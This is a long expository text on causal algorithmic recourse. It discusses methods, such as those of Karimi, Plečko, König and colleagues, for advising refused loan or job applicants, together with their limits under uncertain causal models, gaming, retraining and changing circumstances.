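A person can change some features only indirectly, by changing other features that affect them. A credit score, for example, is mutable (it can change) but not actionable (she cannot set it directly). A bank balance is actionable, and a birthplace is immutable. If features did not affect one another, any feature she could not set directly would be immutable.

Methods that treat features as independent handle credit scores poorly. If the search keeps the score fixed, it ignores that paying debts regularly would raise it, and the explanation may require more change than necessary. Letting the score vary freely may produce a recommendation to raise it without any indication of how to do so.

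The second optimisation problem handles this by forbidding interventions on the credit score while still letting it change through the equations. For an immutable feature, Karimi and colleagues also forbid interventions on its causes, because the model would otherwise predict a change in a feature that cannot change. In their example, treating race as immutable means treating birthplace as immutable too.

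Whether a person can take an action may also depend on other facts. Someone on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit. A patient may need medication to control her blood pressure before she can have heart surgery, so the order of the actions also matters.

None of these limits follows from the structural causal model, so someone has to supply them from knowledge of the person and her circumstances. Even a search with a perfect causal model could recommend something impossible if nobody had entered the relevant limit.

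### Delays and changing circumstances

One limitation of the causal formulation is that its equations give the eventual effect of an action, but not how long it takes. Beretta considers someone who wants a higher salary, in a model where college education improves skills and skills raise salary. She could take a training course, which improves her skills directly, or go to college, which takes years. If education has a large enough effect on skills in the equations, the search will recommend college.

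Counterfactual explanations may generally tend to recommend changes whose effects are slow to arrive. A small change to a feature at the start of a long causal chain, or to one that affects many other features, can have large effects. A method that penalizes changes only by their size will favor such features and ignore how long their effects may take.

Beretta proposes adding a second term to the cost:

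cost = size of the changes + λ × time until the effects arrive

λ determines how much delay matters. A simple version measures delay by the longest causal path from the features the person changes to the outcome. For someone who has to buy a house within two months, a fixed deadline may work better than a penalty for delay. Either way, someone has to estimate the delays, because an ordinary structural causal model does not contain them.

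Another limitation, as Plečko and colleagues point out, is that a structural counterfactual holds a person's background terms fixed, though they may change before she applies again.

They use the example of a student who scores 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours would add 1 to her score, so she would just have passed if everything else had been the same. But her score also depends on her ability, which stays the same for the resit, and on her sleep and stress, which may change. If these vary as they did before the first exam, someone who knows only her first score should give her a 50% chance of passing after she attends office hours.

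The mortgage applicant could have the same problem. Her balance is $2,500 higher than her salary alone would predict. Suppose this is because she had no large bills last year, and next year is more typical, so her background term falls to zero. The recommended salary of $85,000 would have got her original application approved, but next year it would leave her with $25,500 in the bank and a score of $212,500, and the bank would refuse her.

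### A demonstration on German credit records

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on records of German credit customers, using gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period as features. In their causal model, gender and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the period. They treated gender as immutable and allowed age only to increase. The person could choose the amount but could not set the period directly, though it could change as a result of other changes.

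One customer, a 32-year-old man, had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the classifier labeled him a risk. The earlier approach recommended waiting six years and applying for the same amount. The causal method recommended applying the following year for $800 less, and predicted that the repayment period would fall to 22 months as a result. By the paper's measure, following this advice took 42% less effort.

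According to the same causal model, the man's age affects how much he borrows. Waiting six years would generally not give him the profile described in the counterfactual explanation unless he kept the amount fixed.

The 42% also depends on how the measure compares years with dollars. For the figures to work out, borrowing $800 less must count as much as waiting about two and a half years. That $800 is 41% of the money he had asked for, and if he needed the full amount, the smaller loan might be no use to him.

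Karimi and colleagues then compared the two approaches for 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Earlier methods recommended actions that required on average 39% (± 24) more effort than those from the causal method when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% (± 8) more when it was a decision tree.

Proposition 4.1 already implies that the causal method cannot cost more than advice that works. The experiment adds the size of the difference, which depends on the cost measure and the causal equations.

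Karimi and colleagues obtained the equations by fitting a linear regression of each feature on its assumed causes. A regression shows how repayment periods differ between customers who borrow different amounts, but the recommendation depends on how much this man's period would change if he borrowed less. The two agree if the assumed causes are right, the relationship is linear, and nothing outside the model affects both features. But a customer's income, for example, could easily affect both how much he borrows and how quickly he repays.

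The experiment could not detect such an error, because the same equations produced the recommendations and predicted their results. Nobody acted on the advice and applied again, so the percentages compare calculated effort within an assumed model. They do not show how much effort real applicants would save or how many would get a loan. Karimi and colleagues present the experiments as illustrations and say the method's main limitation is its reliance on the true causal model, which is rarely known.

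## What if the causal model is unknown?

The recommendations for German credit customers relied on equations that the researchers had estimated by regression. A bank might likewise draw a plausible causal graph, with an arrow from salary to savings for example, but it would have to assume a form for the equation and estimate how salary affects savings. Karimi and colleagues show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that such estimates cannot in general guarantee recourse, however much data the bank collects.

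### Two models that fit the same data

Their proof compares two structural causal models, A and B, with three features. The equations for two of the features are the same in both models:

X₁ := U₁

X₂ := X₁ × (1 − U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are fair coin flips that come out as 0 or 1. A further background term, U₃, is a whole number from 0 to K, with every value equally likely. The equation for X₃ depends on whether X₁ and X₂ are equal:

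| | If X₁ and X₂ differ | If X₁ and X₂ are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | X₃ := X₂ if U₃ = 0, otherwise X₁ | X₃ := U₃ |
| Model B | X₃ := X₂ if U₃ = 0, otherwise X₁ | X₃ := K − U₃ |

If every value of U₃ from 0 to K is equally likely, so is every value of K − U₃. Models A and B therefore give X₃ the same probabilities for any values of X₁ and X₂, whether people happen to have those values or an experimenter sets them, so no survey or randomised trial could distinguish the two models.

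For a person with features (1, 0, 0), abduction gives the same result in both models. U₁ = 1 because X₁ is 1, U₂ = 1 because X₂ is 0, and U₃ = 0 because X₃ matches X₂ and not X₁. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would still have been 0. The two would then have been equal, so the person's counterfactual profile is (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, K) in model B.

Suppose K is 10 and a lender approves anyone whose X₃ is at least 5. Changing X₁ to 0 would get this person approved if B is true, but not if A is true. A trial cannot show whether A or B is true, because it measures each person's X₃ under only one value of X₁.

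Karimi and colleagues conclude that if the features a person acts on have causal descendants, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. The problem does not arise when those features have no descendants, as when a relative gives the mortgage applicant $5,000. Even the true equations are sometimes not enough. For a person with features (1, 0, 1), abduction shows only that U₃ is above 0, so changing X₁ to 0 would have a 60% chance of satisfying the lender in model A and a 50% chance in model B.

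Plečko and colleagues give a simpler example than these contrived-looking equations, in which the sign of a background term flips when a person acts. The same idea applies to the mortgage applicant, whose balance was 30% of her salary plus a background term of $2,500. Suppose that for salaries above $80,000 the background term is subtracted instead, so that people who save unusually much on a modest salary save unusually little on a higher one. The background terms are spread evenly around zero, so the range of balances at each salary stays the same and the bank's records look no different. But a raise to $85,000 would now leave her with $23,000 instead of $28,000, and the bank would refuse her again.

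Few people would expect thrift to reverse like this, but they would be relying on their knowledge of people, since the bank's records are not evidence either way. The result also concerns only guarantees, and does not show how often advice based on estimated equations would fail.

### Averaging over plausible equations

Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. One replaces the single estimated equation with a range of plausible ones. It still estimates what would have happened to this particular person, so it belongs to the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy. It assumes that the causal graph is correct, that no hidden factor affects more than one feature, and that each background term is added to its equation and follows a normal distribution. It does not assume a particular shape for each equation.

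1. Start with a Gaussian process for each equation. This is a probability distribution over curves, usually chosen so that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs.
2. Fit it to the records, which makes curves that pass near the data more probable. The plausible curves stay far apart where there are few records.
3. Infer the person's background terms. Each plausible curve leaves a different remainder when subtracted from her actual value, so the result is a distribution and not a single number.
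4. Set the features that she would act on, draw values for their descendants in causal order, and submit each resulting profile to the classifier.
5. Choose the cheapest action that passes this test:

average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

Here the classifier's score runs from 0 to 1, with approval at 0.5, and γ sets the safety margin. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.04, the required average score is 0.58, so an average of 0.60 passes. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the required average rises to 0.66, and 0.60 fails.

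### Averaging over similar people

The alternative makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would turn out on average for people who resemble the applicant, which is an interventional question. It still requires the causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

The method keeps every feature that the action cannot affect at the applicant's own value. For each descendant of the features the action changes, it then draws a value from those found among people who share the applicant's new values for that descendant's direct causes. If the graph is right, ordinary records are enough to estimate these distributions. Karimi and colleagues use a neural network for each descendant to generate a plausible value from its direct causes and random noise. The action must pass the same test as before.

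However, the method discards the information that the descendants carry about the individual. The mortgage applicant and the man who earned the same but had only $20,000 in the bank would receive the same advice about salary. At $85,000, about 16% of customers would get the loan, and at $90,000 half would. Without a safety margin, the method would recommend $90,000 to both, although she needs only $85,000 and he needs $95,000. With γ set to 2 and a classifier that returns only 0 or 1, the test requires an approval rate of about 95%, which means a salary of about $98,000. Both would then get the loan, but she would have aimed for a salary $13,000 higher than she needed.

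The choice of method depends partly on what the background terms represent. Karimi and colleagues suggest the individual method if these terms mostly capture lasting traits, and the group method if they also capture circumstances that may change between applications. A bank could use one method for savings and the other for the length of a loan.

### How often the recommendations worked

Karimi and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated worlds, where they knew the true equations and could check what each action would do. Three of the worlds had three features each. The fourth was loosely modelled on the German credit data and had seven, including education, income, savings and loan amount. The table gives the share of 100 recommendations that worked, followed by the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges. The loan figures are for a linear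 classifier.

| Basis of the recommendation | Linear equations | Curved equations, added background terms | Background terms not simply added | Loan world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (10.9) | 100% (20.1) | 100% (13.2) | 100% (15.8) |
| One fitted line per equation | 100% (11.0) | 54% (20.6) | 98% (14.0) | 19% (15.4) |
| One fitted curve per equation | 90% (10.7) | 91% (20.6) | 70% (13.2) | 41% (15.6) |
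| Gaussian processes | 100% (12.2) | 100% (21.9) | 95% (13.4) | 100% (18.0) |
| Similar people | 89% (12.1) | 98% (26.0) | 100% (13.6) | 94% (23.7) |

In the loan world, the recommendations that succeeded only 19% of the time required almost the same effort as those based on the true equations. The search picks the action that takes the least effort among those predicted to lead to approval, so even a small error in the equations can leave the person just short. The Gaussian processes raised success to 100% for about 14% more effort than the true equations required. Much of that improvement probably comes from the safety margin, since a single fitted curve is also flexible and succeeded only 41% of the time.

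Wrong equations did less harm with some loan classifiers. The fitted lines succeeded 80% of the time with a neural network and 94% with a random forest. The perfect score for similar people in the third world depended on the search method. When the researchers replaced the gradient search with a grid of 20 values per feature, that score fell to 94%, and the score for Gaussian processes fell from 95% to 88%.

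All the methods in these tests were given the correct causal graph, and the simulations had no hidden common causes. The success rates therefore measure only the effect of not knowing the equations, and not the effect of other causal errors, such as a wrong graph.

### Holding the wrong facts fixed

Interventional reasoning can go wrong for reasons unrelated to estimation. Plečko and colleagues describe a classifier that approves anyone with at least three of four yes-or-no features. They don't name the features, but one could be having a job and another having an employer's pension. Only people with jobs can have the pension, and half of them do.

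An applicant has none of the four features. She plans to get a job and acquire one other feature besides a pension, so she will succeed only if the job comes with a pension, which gives her a 50% chance. Suppose an analyst instead estimates her chance from the approval rate among people who take these two steps and who, like her, have neither a pension nor the remaining feature. That rate is zero, because these people have only two of the four features. The analyst has assumed that she will still lack a pension after she gets a job, but she lacks one now only because she has no job.

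Plečko and colleagues present this as a reason why recourse needs counterfactual reasoning. Their argument rules out that particular calculation, but not the similar-people method of 2020. That method holds fixed only features that the action cannot affect, so it would draw a new value for the pension and also arrive at 50%. Its weakness is the one in the mortgage example, where it does not use the evidence that she saves more than most.

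### What records and repeat applications can identify

Background terms can change between applications, so Plečko and colleagues ask what will happen when the applicant acts and applies again, an outcome that a bank can observe.

They begin with a bank that has only ordinary records. It can still learn something if the changeable part of people's circumstances follows the same distribution after they act as it did before. The balances of people who have moved to a salary of $85,000 will then be spread like those of customers who already earn that much. (This fails if, for instance, people do better on a second attempt because they have had practice.)

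The records do not show where in that spread a particular person will end up. The mortgage applicant's balance is higher than that of about 84% of customers on her salary. Plečko and colleagues describe the link between her old and new positions with a single number, τ:

- If τ is 1, she keeps her position exactly. She will have $28,000 and get the loan.
- If τ is 0, her old position does not help to predict her new one, and her chance is 16%.
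- If τ is strongly negative, high savers tend to become low savers, as in the example of reversed thrift.

The two 2020 methods correspond to τ = 1 and τ = 0. Ordinary records cannot determine τ, so Plečko and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several values of τ to see how much the chance of approval changes. They did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, and the predicted outcomes spread out as τ fell from 1 to 0.7.

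A bank that records the same people before and after they act can estimate τ and test whether one number describes the link adequately. In a simulation based on the home equity data, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 people who had acted after a refusal, the test usually detected when everyone had moved up the ranking.

With enough paired records, the bank can drop these assumptions and predict a person's new value directly from her old value and the old and new values of its causes. If the equations are linear and the background terms before and after have correlation ρ, using the old value lowers the unpredictable variance from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², a 64% reduction when ρ is 0.8.

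The impossibility result still holds. The bank can use paired records to estimate a probability for the next application, but it cannot learn from them what would have happened under the original circumstances unless those circumstances have barely changed. It must also assume that whether people follow its advice depends only on features it has recorded. If determined people are more likely to follow the advice and also save more, the advice will look better in the records than it is.

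### Uncertain arrows

All these methods start from a causal graph, which may be in doubt. If high salaries and high balances go together, an arrow in either direction could explain it. More features can rule out some graphs, but often several remain that imply the same patterns of dependence in the data. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for actions that work whichever of these graphs is true.

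One example is a mortgage applicant whose bank cannot tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. Saving more would also lower the applicant's debt in the first case, but not in the second. The action that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort but succeeds under both graphs, because the result no longer depends on which one affects the other.

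Sometimes no action works under every possible graph. Suppose a lender looks only at debt and the applicant can change only her savings. If the arrow runs from debt to savings rather than from savings to debt, changing her savings doesn't affect the decision, so no action works under both graphs. In a constructed example with 100 applicants, Li and colleagues found an action for everyone when they considered 15 possible graphs. With 17 graphs they found one for 66 people, with 19 for nine, and with 20 for nobody. Exact calculations confirmed that no action existed for the remaining applicants.

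The researchers therefore also tried a weaker requirement, that an action work on graphs carrying a given share of the total weight. They fitted Gaussian processes to each graph and looked for the action that met this requirement with the least effort. The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated people in each setting, with all graphs weighted equally.

| Number of features | Must work on every graph: advised / succeeded | Must work on 80% of graphs: advised / succeeded |
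|---|---|---|
| 3 | 906 / 896 | 925 / 882 |
| 10 | 548 / 507 | 688 / 349 |
| 20 | 341 / 251 | 436 / 184 |

With 20 features, 95 more people received advice under the weaker requirement, but 67 fewer were helped. An action could meet this requirement while failing on four of the 20 possible graphs, and the true graph was often one of those four. All 436 recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a recommendation will work. There were also 90 failures under the strict requirement, even though the true graph was among those tested. Li and colleagues had estimated the equations from only 128 records.

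In a simulated loan problem, the weaker requirement helped many more people. When people could not change their savings directly, requiring advice to work under all eight graphs produced advice for 19 people out of 1,000, and it worked for 17. Requiring it to work under half of the graphs produced advice for 202, and it worked for 186.

A bank could give more weight to graphs that its experts find plausible, but this can make its recommendations less reliable if the experts are wrong. In another test with 500 people, equal weights led to 205 recommendations, of which 162 worked. Li and colleagues then put 80% of the weight on a wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated the benefits of acting. The number of recommendations rose to 258, but only 38 worked.

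The candidate graphs in these experiments always included the true one, but a bank that inferred its graphs from limited data might exclude it. A missing arrow causes the bank to overlook a side effect, while a reversed arrow can cause it to overlook a real effect and predict a false one. An extra arrow often does less harm, because with enough records the estimated effect may be close to zero.

### Hidden common causes

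Karimi and colleagues, Plečko and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects two or more of the features. Family wealth could easily violate this assumption, because it might both help someone into a well-paid career and provide her with savings.

Suppose the bank's records show an extra 30 cents of savings for each extra dollar of salary, but the salary causes only 10 cents of that. The other 20 cents reflects family wealth. The bank recommends a raise of $10,000 to the mortgage applicant, expecting her balance to reach $28,000. It reaches only $26,000, so her score is $215,000 and the bank refuses her. She would have needed a raise of about $16,700.

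More records would make the bank more certain of the 30 cents without correcting the error. The safety margin would also shrink and offer less protection, because the plausible curves would draw closer together around the wrong answer. Considering every arrow between salary and savings would not help either, since none of those graphs includes family wealth.

Karimi and colleagues mention several possible responses but leave them for later work. A bank could restrict its advice to actions whose effects it can still identify, or use other recorded features as stand-ins for the hidden cause. It could also use experimental data. If an experimenter gave raises to randomly chosen customers, the results would show the average effect of 10 cents, though not how a particular customer would respond.

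Another option is to work with bounds. If the bank knows only that the effect lies between zero and 30 cents, the applicant needs a raise of between $10,000 and $25,000. A $25,000 raise is enough anywhere in that range, and it is the same raise that a counterfactual explanation gives if it leaves her balance unchanged.

### Is a causal model too much to ask?

Accurate causal models are hard to build, so Wachter and colleagues avoided them, and a bank might prefer to do the same. Karimi and colleagues reply that advice which treats features as independent also assumes a causal graph, one with no arrows between features. Drawing the graph at least lets customers and regulators see that assumption and dispute it.

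This reply is convincing for advice, but not for explanations that only describe how the classifier treats a form. Even advice doesn't require a complete causal model, because the side effects of changing a feature matter only if the person might act on that feature and those effects influence the decision.

A wrong causal model may do more harm than none, but the available experiments do not measure the harm from wrong models and from ignoring causal links on the same scale. In the German credit tests, ignoring causal links increased the calculated effort by 39% to 65%, assuming that the causal equations were right. The 2020 simulations measured failures from wrong equations but did not include methods that treat features as independent. Karimi and colleagues considered that comparison unnatural because it was unclear whether such methods should let the descendants of a changed feature change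 too, or count the effort of keeping them constant.

Li and colleagues also measured the harm from wrong equations, using a world with a known graph and curved equations. Fitted lines produced recommendations for 995 of 1,000 people, but only 645 of those recommendations worked. Gaussian processes with a safety margin produced fewer recommendations, 893, but 888 of them worked.

In the mortgage example, the bank recommends a $25,000 raise if it ignores the link between salary and savings, and a $10,000 raise if it assumes that each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents of savings. The table shows the result of each raise for different true effects of salary on savings, with a score of $225,000 needed for approval.

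| True effect of $1 of salary on savings | Score after a $25,000 raise | Score after a $10,000 raise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents more | $262,500, approved | $225,000, approved |
| 10 cents more | $237,500, approved | $215,000, refused |
| None | $225,000, approved | $210,000, refused |
| 10 cents less | $212,500, refused | $205,000, refused |

Ignoring the link is the safer error here. It makes the applicant do more than she needs to, but it fails only if a raise reduces her savings. Using the causal model reduces the change she has to make by $15,000 if the model is right, but she will be refused if it overstates the effect of a raise on her savings.

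The comparison has a different result for the lender that subtracts spending from income. Its applicant spends half of any extra income, so he needed a raise of 1, but advice that ignored the extra spending recommended only 0.5. If a model wrongly puts the share at 60%, the recommended raise is 1.25, which is enough. If it puts the share at 30%, the recommended raise is about 0.71, which is too small but closer to what he needs than 0.5.

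Treating features as independent tends to waste the applicant's effort when the side effect helps, and tends to produce advice that fails when the side effect hurts. A bank could tell which error to expect even if it knew only the direction of the effect.

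## Does recourse still hold when the person returns?

A bank that knows how a raise affects savings can predict how a raise will change an applicant's next application. But she also needs the bank to judge that application by the same rule as before. By the time she returns, the bank may have replaced its model, possibly because so many refused applicants followed its advice. The new model's decision will depend partly on whether she has become more likely to repay or only appears to have.

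### Causes and symptoms

Suppose a lender considers two features: whether an applicant has a steady job, and whether his latest bank statement is free of overdrafts. With the target included, the causal graph is:

steady job → able to repay → no overdraft

A steady job enables a borrower to repay a loan, while an overdraft is only a symptom of being unable to. Both help to predict repayment, so a model fitted to past customers will use them. The lender might truthfully tell a refused applicant that he would have got the loan if he had no overdraft. He could then clear the overdraft by borrowing from a friend on the day the bank issues his statement, which would change the prediction without making him more likely to repay.

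Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse does not prevent this, because it too requires only that the classifier's decision change. If clearing the overdraft is the easiest way to change the decision, the method will recommend it.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a favourable prediction "acceptance", a favourable target "improvement", and acceptance without improvement "gaming". They simulate a hospital that admits untested visitors if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of these are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection status 95% of the time. A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 visitors admits everyone without symptoms and nobody else.

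In the simulation, vaccination costs 0.5 and suppressing symptoms, for example with cough drops, costs 0.1. Causal recourse therefore recommends cough drops. Every refused visitor who takes them gets in, although about 95% of these people are infected.

A feature can mislead without being a symptom. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, an earlier paper by König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), describes an insurer whose model treats owning a minivan as a sign of low risk because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. Buying one lowers a driver's predicted risk without making him drive more carefully.

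### Improvement-focused recourse

The 2022 paper replaces the requirement that the decision change with a requirement about the target:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y′ = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here a is an action, x is the person's current features, Y′ is the target after the action, and γ is the required probability of a good outcome, such as 0.95. Only causes of the target can change it, so this method never recommends acting on a symptom. In the hospital example, it would recommend vaccination.

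The individual version needs a complete SCM that includes an equation for the target. The target's value is usually unknown for the person asking, since a bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The method therefore performs abduction for both possible values and weights the results by their probabilities. Like the 2020 method, the group version averages over similar people, so it needs only the causal graph, provided there are no hidden common causes.

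Improvement does not guarantee approval, because a model may fail to recognise it. König and colleagues derive a lower limit on the chance of approval, η, for models whose average score after the action equals the true probability of improvement, γ. If the model approves scores above t, an approved person's score is at most 1 and a refused person's is at most t. The average therefore satisfies γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives:

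η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of approval is at least 90%. The best possible ordinary model meets the condition for the group version, because acting on causes leaves the relation between features and target unchanged. This again requires no hidden common causes, and new profiles that fall within the range of the training data. For the individual version, the lender needs a special model that also takes as input the applicant's old features and the actions she took.

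König and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, with ten runs of 200 people each. The table compares counterfactual explanations with individual improvement-focused recourse at γ = 0.95. The refitted models are other models of similar accuracy fitted to the same data.

| Setting | Method | Target improved | Original model accepts | Refitted models accept | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
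| Three features, all causes | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | Counterfactual explanation | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
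| Covid screening | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Causal recourse did little better than counterfactual explanations, with improvement rates of 49%, 23%, 0% and 0% at the same confidence level. In the programming setting, it recommended that job applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while improvement-focused recourse recommended earning a degree or gaining experience. Much of the difference in cost arises because the researchers assigned a cost of 5 to one level of education and 0.0001 to one extra GitHub contribution. All the methods also had correct causal knowledge.

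The refitted models in the Covid row accepted everyone who gamed, but they had learned only from the original data, in which symptoms still indicated infection. Their results therefore don't show that gaming is safe. In the smaller hospital example, König and colleagues also retrained the model on equal numbers of visitors from before and after the advice. The new model refused everyone who was unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. Cough drops would then work only for those who were already vaccinated, about 13% of the people originally refused.

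### Strategic classification

Researchers in the related field of strategic classification study what happens when people change their features in response to a rule they know or can guess. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced the problem in 2016. In these studies, people usually work out the best response themselves, whereas a bank that offers recourse works it out for them.

A lender that expects gaming can change its rule. Suppose every customer of the mortgage bank can borrow $2,000 for the day of the statement, which adds $10,000 to each score. The bank could raise its threshold from $225,000 to $235,000 to compensate, but it would then refuse an honest applicant who scores exactly $225,000 without borrowing. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that efforts to prevent gaming can burden applicants unduly.

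The lender could also stop using the symptom, but its predictions would usually become less accurate. In the hospital example, symptoms alone identify infection correctly 95% of the time, and vaccination status alone does so 91% of the time. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues found in 2020 that predicting accurately, encouraging improvement and recovering the true causal mechanism generally conflict unless the designer can measure all the causes.

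König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup propose keeping the accurate model and restricting the advice instead. This stops the lender from recommending gaming, but applicants can still discover how to game the model on their own.

### Is the applicant owed any route to approval?

One can object that the lender, not the applicant, chose to judge people by a symptom. If other customers get loans because their statements are clean, she has a claim to be told that a clean statement would be enough for her too. A clean statement may also be much easier to get than a better job.

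The objection is most persuasive for people the model misjudges. In the hospital example, about 35% of vaccinated visitors with symptoms do not have Covid. A vaccinated visitor with hay fever has nothing left to improve, and taking cough drops would correct the model's mistake.

Some rules are also hard to defend. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) imagine a university that judges applicants partly by how many books their families own. Buying 1,000 books would not make an applicant a better student, but an applicant from a home with few books could reasonably blame the rule.

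König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept part of this objection. They say gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They also recommend giving people who want to contest or audit a decision a fuller explanation of the model, even if this reveals ways to game it. For example, if someone is refused entry to an event because of a spurious link between Covid and her country of origin, she should be able to find that out.

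However, they would guarantee approval only for advice that improves the target. A lender that guarantees approval for gaming commits itself to wrong decisions, but without a guarantee, the applicant may make the effort for nothing. This compromise satisfies her claim to information but not a claim to approval. The case for withholding approval is also weaker for people like the visitor with hay fever, since approving her would be the right decision.

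### Retraining

Lenders regularly refit their models to new data, which can change the parameters even if nobody has followed any advice. Robust recourse is advice that works for every model in a specified range. Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues proposed one method, ROAR, in 2021. It searches for advice that still works when the model's parameters shift by a limited amount.

In the mortgage example, the bank multiplies the balance by 5. If retraining might reduce that weight to 4.5, an applicant who earns $75,000 needs a balance of $33,333 to be sure of reaching the threshold, because 75,000 + 4.5 × 33,333 ≈ 225,000. She has $25,000, so she must add about $8,300 instead of $5,000. This margin protects her only if the weight does not fall below the bank's estimate of 4.5.

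Advice itself can cause a much larger shift. If enough people pad their GitHub profiles, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, and an employer's next model may ignore it. Avasarala and colleagues treat recourse combined with retraining as a case of performative prediction, in which predictions change the data that later models learn from.

The 2025 paper by König and colleagues defines when recourse advice remains valid after people follow it and the model is retrained. A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if the best possible retrained model still accepts every profile in that group that the original model accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The definition assumes that the approval threshold stays the same.

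If there are no hidden common causes, performative validity can fail in only two ways. The advice may be to change an effect of the target, as with the cough drops. Or information about such effects may influence who receives advice or what the advice is. The second problem can arise even if everyone is advised to change only causes.

To show this, König and colleagues describe an employer that considers degrees and GitHub activity. Half of the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and those without one if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while applicants without one are active if and only if they are qualified.

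Of the applicants with degrees, 55% are qualified, so a model with a threshold of 50% accepts them all. It rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55. Suppose these applicants all earn degrees and become active on GitHub, as graduates do. Only about 18% of them, those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, are now qualified.

If this group makes up 20% of the new training data, only about 43% of applicants with degrees and GitHub activity are qualified. The retrained model rejects them all, including people who had their degrees from the start. The advice to get a degree made some applicants qualified, but only people with low autonomy received it, and their low autonomy isn't visible in their new profiles.

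König and colleagues identify two conditions under which this problem disappears, so that advice to change only causes remains valid:

- The unobserved influences on the target and its effects are drawn afresh before the next application. One example is a psychiatric patient asking to spend a day outside, whose assessment depends partly on that day's weather and on which questions the examiner picks.
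- These influences stay the same, but the features reveal the same information about them before and after the action. This holds in many common models, including linear ones in which the background terms are added.

Neither condition protects advice to change effects. The guarantee therefore covers improvement-focused recourse, but not counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse.

König and colleagues tested this with five types of simulated equations and a model of college grades fitted to real data. They made the effect easier to change than the cause. When the training data included people who had followed the advice, acceptance in the grades example fell by nearly 80 percentage points for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, acceptance did not change in any setting, even where the theory did not guarantee this. If they had set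 the difficulty of each change differently, the methods that failed might have recommended changing causes, so these results do not show how often advice would fail in practice.

### Limited places

Even applicants who have genuinely improved may be refused again if the number of places is limited. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and gives them to the 100 highest scorers. If 30 refused applicants raise their scores above the old cut-off and nobody drops out, 130 people are now above it, and 30 of them will not get a loan even if the model has not changed.

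Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing who receives advice and what score they should aim for, accounting for the expected shift in the threshold. In experiments, giving each person their own target score allowed more of the advice to succeed, but at a higher cost. A common target generally balanced cost and success better when the required success rate was low or moderate.

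*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses the same problem when people keep reapplying. Its recommendations are meant to stay valid for a chosen period, so that applicants can delay without needing new advice.

### The passage of time

A person's circumstances can follow a trend between applications as well as vary by chance. Suppose the mortgage applicant takes two years to save an extra $5,000, while rising rent reduces her balance by $1,000 a year. She returns with $28,000 and a score of $215,000, and the bank refuses her. Another $2,000 would have been enough after two years, but not after three.

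De Toni and colleagues study this problem with the classifier and the relation between features and target held fixed, so that only people's features change over time. They prove three results:

- Individual causal recourse cannot in general find the best future action unless the background terms do not vary, which would make the world fully deterministic.
- Group recourse remains optimal if the features are stationary, meaning roughly that their averages and patterns of variation stay the same. Under a trend, the best action may depend on when the person acts.
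- For any fixed safety margin, some trend and some delay will make the advice fail.

Recalculating the advice when the person returns does not solve the problem, because the new actions also take time. De Toni and colleagues instead forecast the range of situations that someone with her present features might be in when her action takes effect, then look for an action that works across that range.

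The test used simulated records based on loan data, with artificial trends added. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked when people acted at different time steps. The methods learned from data up to step 50, and all except the forecasting method used the larger of two fixed safety margins.

| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features treated as independent | 91% | 54% | 57% | 17% |
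| Individual causal recourse | 92% | 65% | 66% | 24% |
| Group causal recourse | 78% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| Group causal recourse with forecasts | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better partly because it recommended changes to income, the feature with a trend, while the other methods left income out. But its results at step 100 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

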